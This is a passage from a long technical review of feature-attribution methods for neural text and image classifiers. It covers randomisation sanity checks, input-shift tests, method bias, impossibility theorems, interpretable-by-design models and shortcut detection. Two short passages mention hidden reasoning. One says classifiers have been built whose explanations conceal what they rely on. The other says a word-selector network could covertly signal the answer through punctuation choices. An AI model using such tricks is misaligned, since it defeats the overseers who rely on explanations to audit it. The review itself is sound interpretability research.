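For the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed much better with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that any of them is faithful.

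SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2, so the low correlations may mean that the probe uses latents differently from GPT-2. They don't show that SHAP explains the probe inaccurately, and for the linear probe the SHAP values are exact. The study is better evidence against using a probe to explain a language model, a practice that assumes both rely on the same features. It covers one small model, one layer and one pair of words. When the researchers repeated the test on random samples of 20 latents, the positive results were no longer significant after statistical correction.

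They also edited sentences so that the source of the change was known. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the latents whose activity had changed from the others with an AUC of 0.792, where guessing gives 0.5. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.520. They suggest that a deletion changes many latents, each too little to detect.

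### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues coined the term "disagreement problem" for the conflict between explanations of the same prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's group compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5.

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, as they do for "good" in the toy sentence. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods use the same reference, path and way of removing features. A user should therefore check these choices first. If they match and a method relies on random samples, the user should then check whether its result changes on a rerun with new samples.

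Agreement between attribution methods also needs scrutiny. In a ReLU network, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same result as gradient times input, so agreement between those two adds no evidence of faithfulness. Agreement between methods that work differently is more useful, but the methods may still share a mistaken assumption, such as that words contribute independently.

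When the methods still differ, the user can often ask a more specific question than which word matters and test it on the classifier. For example, to find out whether a review would still count as negative without "good", the user can remove the word and run the classifier again. In the toy example, the score rises from −2 to 0.5, so the review no longer counts as negative. This result may depend on how the word is removed, and trying a second replacement, such as another adjective, shows how much. If the user instead needs each word's share of the score, the explanation should state which method and reference produced the shares.

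## Does the explanation depend on the model? Randomisation tests and method biases

Deletion tests change the input, but researchers can also keep the input fixed and change the model. An attribution should reflect what the model has learned, so it should change if the model loses that learning. Passing this test doesn't prove that a method is faithful, since a program that returned random numbers would also pass, but a method that fails has a serious fault.

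### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares each new heatmap with the original. The second trains a network of the same design on shuffled labels. This network can memorise its training images, but on new images it does no better than guessing, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a normally trained network.

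They ran the first test on a large classifier of photographs and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and the second on the small networks only. They compared heatmaps using the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with and without their signs, and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the local patterns of two pictures.

Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the activation maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test because its heatmaps hardly changed. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found a bug in the program that had exaggerated this result for the early layers. In their run, the guided heatmaps still did not change when the last layer was randomised.

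Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their heatmaps for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks of layers were randomised. The correlation with the original heatmap stayed high when the signs of the attributions were ignored, but fell to zero almost immediately when they were included.

The toy classifier shows how both can happen. Suppose the output weights change from 1 and −2 to −1 and 1.5. The score of "not good film" changes from −2 to 1, and gradient times input for the three words changes from −4, −2 and 0 to 3, 1 and 0. The rank correlation between the old and new attributions is 1 if we ignore the signs, because the words keep their order, but −1 if we include them, because the order is reversed. A heatmap that showed only the sizes would therefore look much the same for both classifiers, even though their scores for the text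 have opposite signs.

The bird stays visible because these methods multiply by the input, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still resembles the picture. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps. A heatmap that traces an object's outline may therefore contain little information about the classifier.

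The first version of their paper compared only absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that this made integrated gradients look worse than they are. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black reference image they all get a score of zero, whatever the weights. Even if only half of the pixels are shared zeros, two otherwise random heatmaps have a rank correlation above 0.8. Among the other pixels, the correlation of absolute values fell to about 0.4, which is also the correlation between two heatmaps made by multiplying the image by random numbers. Integrated gradients therefore do depend on the weights, but taking absolute values hides much of this dependence.

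### Why some backward rules ignore later layers

Sixt and colleagues extended the weight test to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and found that several variants fail. The clearest case is the β-rule with β = 0, which passes relevance only along positive contributions. It divides each neuron's relevance into positive shares that add up to 1, so each backward step works like taking an average, and repeated averaging removes differences.

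Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. The table follows two explanations that start from opposite ends:

| Layers passed | Start at the first neuron | Start at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
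| 3 | 0.583 and 0.417 | 0.556 and 0.444 |

Each layer reduces the difference between the two explanations to 30% of its previous value. After five layers they differ by about 0.002, although they started from different neurons.

In general, the shares in layer $l$ form a matrix $Z_l^+$ with no negative entries, and the heatmap is the product of these matrices and the starting relevance $v$. Sixt and colleagues proved that under mild conditions a growing product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

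$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \approx c\,\gamma^{\top}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, v \approx (\gamma \cdot v)\, c$$

The pattern $c$ is the same for every $v$, so the last layers, which distinguish between the classes, can change only the factor that multiplies it. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes this factor.

To measure the effect, they started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and compared the directions of the results. With β = 0, the median cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. In a larger network, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were practically identical.

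| Rule | Does it lose information from later layers? |
|---|---|
| β = 0 | Yes, as the theorem predicts |
| β = 1 | Yes, in the experiments |
| β = 4 | Less in one large network, considerably in another, with noisy heatmaps |
| Basic rule in the last layers, β-rule below | Partly: the last layers change the brightness of regions but not the details |
| Basic rule throughout | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |

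Under the basic rule, shares can be negative, so the repeated averaging does not occur. DeepLIFT avoids this failure because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too.

Most of the work on text is unaffected. Arras and colleagues used essentially the basic rule for their convolutional and recurrent classifiers. Schwarzenberg and colleagues used the equivalent of β = 0, but the effect can only be small across two layers. The smooth heatmaps of image networks are doubtful. Sixt and colleagues suspect that few people noticed the problem because the usual test photographs show a single object, so nobody asked for the explanation of a second class.

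### Objections to the weight test

Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly on tests that randomise the model's weights but well on tests that change the input. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 photographs and covered the regions that each method scored highest with blurred patches. The class probability fell faster with these methods than with gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The paper gives two reasons for the conflict between the tests.

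First, noise helps a method in the weight randomisation test. SSIM contains the covariance of the two heatmaps, which is zero on average if the heatmaps are unrelated noise. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so part of their good result may come from the noise rather than from dependence on the weights.

The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can, trained or random, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank in both cases. Many image networks also have residual connections like those in transformers, which let values bypass a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomising a layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, so the explanations should have been similar too.

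Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether the weights have any effect on a heatmap, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Their argument is convincing, although several of them had helped to develop LRP. It does not answer the objection to β = 0, however, because the near-identical heatmaps for the cat and the spaniel came from a trained network whose weights had not been randomised.

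The choice of task may also affect the result. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) used simple tasks of their own and found that some of the reported failures may be artefacts of the tasks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise argues that a failure on one combination of network and task doesn't show that a method ignores the weights in general.

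### Shifting the input

A related test changes the network but not its predictions. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the biases of the first layer to compensate. If a neuron has weights $w$ and bias $b$, its new bias is $b - w \cdot m$, and its sum stays the same:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

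In their main experiment, the pixels of handwritten digits ranged from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%, and they gave identical scores for any given digit. Gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical heatmaps for the two networks. Gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with an all-zero reference produced different ones. Integrated gradients produced identical heatmaps when the reference was a black image, because the value of black shifted from 0 to −1 along with the other pixel values.

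The same change is easy to make in the toy classifier. Add 1 to the first component of every word vector, and lower the bias of filter A from 0 to −1 and that of filter B from −2 to −3. Both filters return the same values as before, so "not good film" still scores −2. The attributions are

| Method | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, before the shift | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, after the shift | −4 | −3 | 0 |
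| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0), before | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0), after | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, reference (1, 0), after | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The shift moves the blank from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The vector (0, 0) now represents a word with negative approval, which was at (−1, 0) before the shift. Using (1, 0) as the reference restores the original attribution, so the test exposes an unsuitable reference more than a fault in integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey similarly trace this kind of sensitivity to papers that don't state their reference.

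Kindermans and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, a uniformly black reference failed as well, and a suitable pattern even made the heatmap of a digit show a hand-drawn cat. A reference shifted by the same pattern would have prevented this, but someone given only the finished network may not know the pattern. Sixt and colleagues note that researchers have also built classifiers whose explanations hide what the classifiers use.

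Normalising the data first would undo a known shift, but it wouldn't make zero a meaningful reference value. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) reports that heatmaps multiplied by the input left out a pair of black sunglasses and highlighted the area around them. With normalisation, the same problem affected grey objects instead. Choosing a reference value is even harder for word vectors because they have no equivalent of black.

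Gradients pass the shift test because the shift changes only the biases, which, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out, methods based on input gradients fail to account for.

### Random weights in text classifiers

On text, the result of the weight test depends on how a method combines the scores of a word's components into one number. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, fine-tuned BERT on film-review sentences and computed integrated gradients, summing the signed scores of each word's components. Once the top layer was randomised, the median similarity to the original attribution was close to zero. Multiplying by the input made no difference here, though it had preserved the structure of photographs. They explain that word vectors have no visible structure, and that positive and negative scores cancel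 in the sum. The evidence is limited because the quantitative results cover at most ten sentences.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran a larger study with four datasets and four models of the BERT family. For the gradient methods, they used the norm of each word's scores, which discards the signs. They compared the top quarter of the tokens for two classifiers, dividing the number of tokens in both selections by the number in either. Two random selections would score about 14%. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of dataset and model:

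| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The two trained classifiers differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of BERT. Their gradient explanations agreed no better with each other than with those of a classifier whose top layers were random. Only Kernel SHAP clearly distinguished the two cases.

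This result is less damaging than it looks, because the "untrained" classifier kept its whole BERT encoder and Binder and colleagues' objection about intact lower layers therefore applies. The missing signs also matter, as in the toy example.

Zafar and colleagues also count it as a failure that the two trained classifiers received different attributions, because the two made the same prediction for 88 to 98% of the texts. But implementation invariance requires identical attributions only for networks that compute the same function, and two classifiers can predict the same class from different features of a text. Integrated gradients satisfy the requirement by construction and still gave these two classifiers different attributions. In practice, though, retraining a classifier can change its explanations even if its predictions hardly change.

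Zafar and colleagues also found that attributions do better than random ones in a deletion test even on the randomised classifiers. For BERT on film-review sentences, they had to remove 26% of the tokens in Kernel SHAP's order to change the predicted class, compared with 49% in random order. They treat this as another failure, but the output of a classifier with random weights still depends on its input, and a faithful method should find the words that determine that output. The result does show that a good deletion score is no evidence that a classifier has learned anything sensible.

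Testing with a single set of random weights can mislead too. In *More Than Words* (2021), one untrained classifier was almost as accurate as the trained one. With five other sets of random weights, its accuracy ranged from 6% to 71% on data where 71% of the texts belonged to one class.

### Texts with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, went further and used data in which no position or token carried information about the class. They made three collections of random 20-token texts and gave each text a random label. One collection mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third put different punctuation marks in random order.

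They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 texts from each collection, with ten random seeds. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance level, with F1 scores from 0.33 to 0.55. Six methods then scored the tokens in 1,000 new texts: LIME, a version of SHAP, and gradients and integrated gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input. If a method has no bias, its highest-scoring tokens should be spread evenly over the 20 positions and over the types of token.

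On full stops and commas, plain gradients for ModernBERT strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients were spread more evenly across positions but selected the full stop more often than the comma.

Three measures describe such preferences. All use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that do not overlap. If $P_a^{(s)}$ is the distribution of top tokens for method $a$ and seed $s$, $P_a$ the pooled distribution for all ten seeds, and $U$ the even distribution, the measures are

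- consistency: the average of $\mathrm{JS}(P_a^{(s)}, P_a^{(s')})$ over all pairs of seeds, where a low value means that the seeds agree
- aggregate bias: $\mathrm{JS}(P_a, U)$, the distance from having no preference
- attribution bias: the average of $\mathrm{JS}(P_a, P_{a'})$ over the other five methods $a'$

In the example above, the aggregate position bias was 0.66 for plain gradients and 0.16 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients also had a bias of 0.10 towards the full stop, which is modest compared with the position bias of plain gradients and means that the full stop ranked first in a little over 60% of the texts.

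Kamp and colleagues also simulated ten sources that picked positions at random. For every combination of model, method and collection, the real distributions differed more between seeds than the simulated ones differed from each other, so sampling noise cannot explain the patterns.

The table gives the aggregate bias, averaged over the six methods:

| Texts | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
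|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stop and comma | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT tends to have less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens, which Kamp and colleagues call a trade-off. One possible reason for the lower position bias is that ModernBERT encodes positions by rotating its queries and keys, while BERT learns a separate vector for each position. With only two models, though, the pattern may be a coincidence.

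The even distribution is also a questionable standard. A classifier trained on random labels may still respond more to the first token than to the others, and a faithful method should then show this. Aggregate bias combines the biases of the model and the method, as Kamp and colleagues acknowledge. Disagreement between methods on the same classifiers is better evidence of method bias, because the methods cannot all be right about which token matters most, though it doesn't show which are wrong.

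Kamp and colleagues suggest that the method that differs most from the others is the most likely to be biased. That method was also furthest from the even distribution in all six cases for position and in four of six for token type. This is partly arithmetic, because if five methods are close to even, a sixth that is far from them must also be far from even.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not detect any of this. Kamp and colleagues report both measures for the punctuation texts, where they were close to zero for every method, including plain gradients. A sufficiency of zero would normally count as excellent, but here the classifier's probability hardly moved whichever tokens were missing. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two measures cannot reveal biased attributions when a model has failed to learn its task. The near-zero values also suggest that the top tokens scored only slightly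 higher than the others, which a ranking does not show.

The biases were mostly much smaller on a task that the classifiers had learned. Kamp and colleagues trained both models to recognise statements about causes, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal. The sentences appeared in all six orders, so the top token should fall equally often in each position. BERT's attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in the non-causal texts. ModernBERT's aggregate bias was 0.01 to 0.03 on the non-causal texts, and on the causal texts it ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for SHAP.

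The methods still ranked different kinds of words highest. LIME's top tokens for BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken", while those from integrated gradients for ModernBERT also included punctuation and topic words such as "temperature" and "regime". The punctuation and topic words look implausible, but ModernBERT may have learned to use the topic as a shortcut, and the bias measures can't rule this out.

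## What has been proved about the limits of attribution

Experiments can show that an attribution method failed on certain models, but not whether a better method would have succeeded. Several theorems address this question for whole families of methods, but each depends on assumptions that a given classifier may not meet.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with a large family of methods including integrated gradients and SHAP, using a feature's attribution to guess how the score would respond to a change in that feature can be no better than chance. People often use attributions this way, for example when they assume that increasing a feature with a high positive attribution would raise the score further.

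A single feature is enough to show why. Let the reference input be 0 and the real input 1, and compare two very small networks:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad f_2(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

The first network's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 between the reference and the input. The second's climbs to 1.5 at the midpoint and falls back to 1. Both scores are 1 higher at the input than at the reference, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1. Integrated gradients does this by averaging the slope along the path. The slope is 1 throughout for the first network, while for the second it is 3 over the first half and −1 over the second half, which also averages to 1. Yet a slight increase in $x$ at the input raises the first score and lowers the second.

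Someone who sees only the attribution has to treat the two networks alike. If they answer "rising" with probability $q$, they are right about the first network with probability $q$ and about the second with probability $1-q$. The two success rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading the attribution can beat a coin toss in the worst case. Their results also apply to detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature, and to recourse, which means advising people what to change to get a better decision.

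Completeness alone determines the attribution in the example because there is only one feature. With several features, it fixes only the total, and how a method divides that total could still be informative. The theorem therefore also requires linearity, which means that the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, integrated gradients and SHAP give each feature exactly what its own function contributes. Replacing $f_1$ with $f_2$ for one of the features leaves every integrated-gradients attribution unchanged but reverses the model's response to that feature.

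*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can be both complete and linear. That is a misreading, since integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem is about what a user can infer from methods that have them.

### How much the premises matter

The theorem requires that the class of possible models include functions that behave one way near the input and compensate elsewhere. Linear models cannot do this, so if a user knows that the model is linear, an attribution of 1 over a distance of 1 means a slope of 1 everywhere. Two ReLUs are enough for a neural network to do it, as $f_2$ shows. But the theorem only proves that such a network exists, and training may seldom produce one that reverses direction so sharply between the reference and the input.

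The reference must also lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about, to leave room for the model's output to compensate. Both attributions give a correct answer to a user who only wants to know how much the score differs from its value at the reference.

The inputs have to be continuous, which is true of word vectors but not of words. Readers are more likely to ask how replacing one word with another would change the score, and attributions can fail to show this too. For "not good film", integrated gradients with a zero reference gave −2, 0 and 0 for the toy classifier. A linear classifier that subtracts 2 for each "not" and ignores all other words would get the same score and attributions. Replacing "good" with "fine" raises the toy classifier's score from −2 to −1 but leaves the linear classifier's score at −2.

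The theorem does not apply to methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient, which correctly gives 1 for $f_1$ and −1 for $f_2$. As stated, the theorem also does not cover the version of SHAP that takes the surrounding features into account when it fills in missing ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model itself. In the example, one extra run at $x = 0.9$ distinguishes the two networks, since the first returns 0.9 and the second 1.1. Their guarantee for a more general procedure needs about 20,000 runs, which is practical for a small classifier but a lot for a large language model. Many practical questions about a text involve only one or two specific edits, so they need only one or two extra runs.

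### What an explanation can rule out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user can learn from an explanation beyond the prediction. They start with the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all functions that the model $f$ might be, given what the user already knows. The prediction for an input $x_0$ narrows this set to the functions $g$ with $g(x_0) = f(x_0)$. The explanation narrows it further to those that would also have received the same explanation. They call an explanation informative if this second step can reduce the possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

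This is a low bar, because ruling out some behaviour in a tiny region around $x_0$ is enough. Even so, common methods fail to reach it when the model could be arbitrarily complex:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with limited slopes | a function whose slopes are limited and can change only at a limited rate |
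| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |

The proof for gradients starts with any function that agrees with the prediction at $x_0$. Changing this function only very close to $x_0$ can give it the required gradient there without altering its values on any given finite sample of other inputs. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out no set of predictions on the sample. The same argument works for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them does not help.

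Some explanations remain informative for complex models. If a method finds the closest input that the model classifies differently, every nearer input must get the original class. But search programs usually cannot guarantee that the input they find is the closest.

These results use a strict standard, under which an explanation rules out a function only if it excludes it with certainty. The set of all differentiable functions also includes many that no training procedure would ever produce, so a user with good reason to think that trained classifiers are fairly smooth could learn more from an explanation. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments for later work and cover only tabular data, not text. They say that explanations are still useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging, and recommend providing information about the model's complexity or stability alongside them.

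### No best method for every neighbourhood

The choice of neighbourhood limits every method that summarises a complex model with a simple one. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods, including LIME, SHAP, gradients and integrated gradients, fit a linear model to the network. They differ in the neighbourhood over which they fit it and in how they measure the error.

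If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple models and $\ell$ the error at one input, the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve is

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x)$$

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju prove in their "no free lunch" theorem that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in another. The explanation is one of the simple models in $\mathcal{G}$, so its error is at least that large at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood containing that input.

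For $f_2$, the gradient at the input gives the line $2 - x$, which is exact from 0.5 upwards but predicts 2 instead of 0 at the reference. The slope from integrated gradients gives the line $x$, which is exact at both ends but wrong by 1 in the middle. The best straight line between 0 and 1 is $x + 0.5$, but it is still wrong by 0.5 at three points. Which of these lines is the best explanation depends on which inputs someone cares about. If the model is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

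### Two good models, two rankings

The theorems so far concern a single model. Another problem arises when the same training data could have produced several equally good models. Zhang and Wallace found that retraining one design changed its average accuracy by up to 1.5 points, and even models with identical accuracy can rely on different words.

Suppose that every training review contains either both "dull" and "boring" or neither. One linear classifier relies entirely on "dull", giving it a weight of −2 and "boring" a weight of 0, and another does the reverse. They make the same prediction for every training review, so we can't use the training data to choose between them. They differ on a new review that contains only "dull", which scores −2 with the first classifier and 0 with the second.

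Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: it ranks one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- Stable: it is the same for all the equally good models.
- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the score.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one good model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. Suppose the two features are the words "dull" and "boring". A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say "dull". If the ranking is stable, "dull" also comes first for the classifier that relies more on "boring". But a faithful ranking of that classifier puts "boring" first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

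Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. This confirms that the argument is valid, but it can't establish that the good models for a given dataset disagree. They therefore surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. The size of the effect depends on the type of model. In random forests, which average many independently trained trees, correlated features end up with nearly equal importance. Lasso, a linear method, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it can give one word all the importance.

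The theorem is about global rankings, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP values, but the same proof works for the words of a single text if two good models rank them in opposite orders. The theorem doesn't undermine the use of an attribution to explain one model. If a classifier relies on "dull", an explanation should show that, whatever another classifier would have done. Treating the ranking as a finding about film reviews is a problem, because training the classifier again might reverse it.

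### Averaging over models

To draw conclusions about the data, Caraker and colleagues recommend leaving some pairs of features unranked. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds and averages each feature's importance across them. In the example, the two words have importances of 2 and 0 in one classifier and 0 and 2 in the other, so both average 1 and are tied.

To decide whether a difference is large enough to rank a pair, they divide the average difference $\bar\Delta$ by its standard error:

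$$Z = \frac{|\bar\Delta|}{\hat\sigma / \sqrt{M}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between models and $M$ is the number of models. They treat a pair as unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96. If the average difference is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, $Z$ is 1.67 with 25 models, so the pair stays tied, and $Z$ is 2.0 with 36 models, so the pair can be ranked.

Training 36 small classifiers is easy, but fine-tuning 36 large transformers may take more compute than the answer justifies. The average also doesn't describe any single model. Neither classifier relies equally on "dull" and "boring", so the tie would mislead someone who wants to know why one of them misclassified their review. DASH is suited to questions about what a training procedure tends to learn, but an attribution for the deployed model is better for explaining that model's decisions.

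### Models built to be interpretable

One response to these limits is to stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that post-hoc explanations are too risky for important decisions and that interpretable models need not be less accurate. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) sets out this position and the practical objections to it. Companies often lack the expertise to design such models, and simple ones such as decision trees cannot compete with pre-trained language models. In many supposedly interpretable networks, only one part is constrained to be interpretable. For example, a network may answer a question by running modules with names like "filter" and "find-max-num", but each module is itself an opaque network that may not do what its name suggests.

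The theorems only partly support Rudin's position. Günther and colleagues' results support using models known to be simple, because explanations of such models are informative. But disagreement between equally good models affects interpretable ones just as much. The two classifiers for "dull" and "boring" are linear and completely transparent, yet they rank the words in opposite orders.

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs language model described earlier, tests whether a large model can be built this way. Before the final layer, the network has to express much of what it has computed in terms of concepts that people can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. The score of a possible output word $y$ is then an exact sum:

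$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts do not account for. A user can also strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the output changes.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues report that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The concept layer takes up 4% of the parameters. In experiments, adding it reduced efficiency by the same small amount across a thousandfold range of compute. Preparation is a larger burden. Guide Labs compiled more than 33,000 concepts, labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them, and trained the model from scratch.

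This is good evidence that built-in explanations need not ruin a language model's performance. However, the sum explains only how the concepts produced the score, and the transformer that computes the concepts is as hard to understand as any other. A concept can also encode information that its label doesn't suggest, such as a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, an example given by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues. The sum would correctly show how much that concept contributed, but a reader would not suspect that gender was involved.

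They also argue that using the same concepts and the same word-masking method across training runs protects explanations from the disagreement between good models. This keeps what the explanation measures constant, but two runs could still give the same concept different weights.

### Models built to be tested

A less drastic change is to keep an ordinary model but train it so that its explanations can be checked. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tune RoBERTa on batches in which half the texts are complete and each of the others has a random share of its tokens masked, anywhere from none to all. Hase and colleagues had used a similar procedure with a narrower range of masking.

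To test whether masked texts are still unusual inputs for the model, they then compare its internal values on texts masked according to an explanation with those on randomly masked validation texts. This test can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. Finally, they run a deletion test and recompute the attribution after each round of masking, because a word may become important only after another has been masked.

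Across 16 datasets, this training did not reduce accuracy, but it took about twice as many passes through the data and did not always converge on two artificial reasoning tasks. Attributions that rely on masking became consistently more faithful. Because checking an explanation now takes only a few runs, a program can also search for the masking order that harms the model's predictions most.

The impossibility theorems do not rule this out because the question is narrower. The measurements concern only what happens when tokens are masked, which the model has learned to handle. They cannot be used to predict how the score would change if "fine" replaced "good". As in other deletion tests, the most damaging order is also not necessarily a faithful one.

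Another approach trains the classifier together with a second network that selects which words the classifier receives. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues warn that the second network can learn to signal the answer through its selection. For example, it could pass on a full stop for every good review and a comma for every bad one. The classifier would be accurate and rely on the selected words, but the reasons for the decision would be hidden in the second network.

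### Keeping attribution for narrower questions

Both kinds of redesign have to happen before or during training, so they cannot help explain a decision that a classifier has already made. For such a classifier, the practical choice is to use each attribution only for what its method measures, and not to predict the effect of some other change.

Attributions can also suggest what to test. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a hiring model whose explanation highlights the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club". The theorems give good reason not to treat the highlight as proof of discrimination, or a missing highlight as proof of fairness. But an auditor can follow up the highlight by changing the word in this CV and many others, running the model again, and comparing the recommendations.

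## Finding faults in classifiers and helping people judge them

By following up highlighted features, as in the hiring example, researchers have found real faults in classifiers, most of them shortcuts. Some call a model that relies on shortcuts a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

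### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises many small patches of an image in one long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to it. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older design.

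Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed that the deep network and the other classifier relied on different things. For a picture of a horse, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the animal, while the other classifier's highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

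Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, tested the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the deep network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the car as a horse. It also recognised boats by the water below them and classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

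The edits are better evidence than the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues made the deep network's heatmaps using the β-rule with β = 1, and Sixt and colleagues later found that this rule loses information from the last layers.

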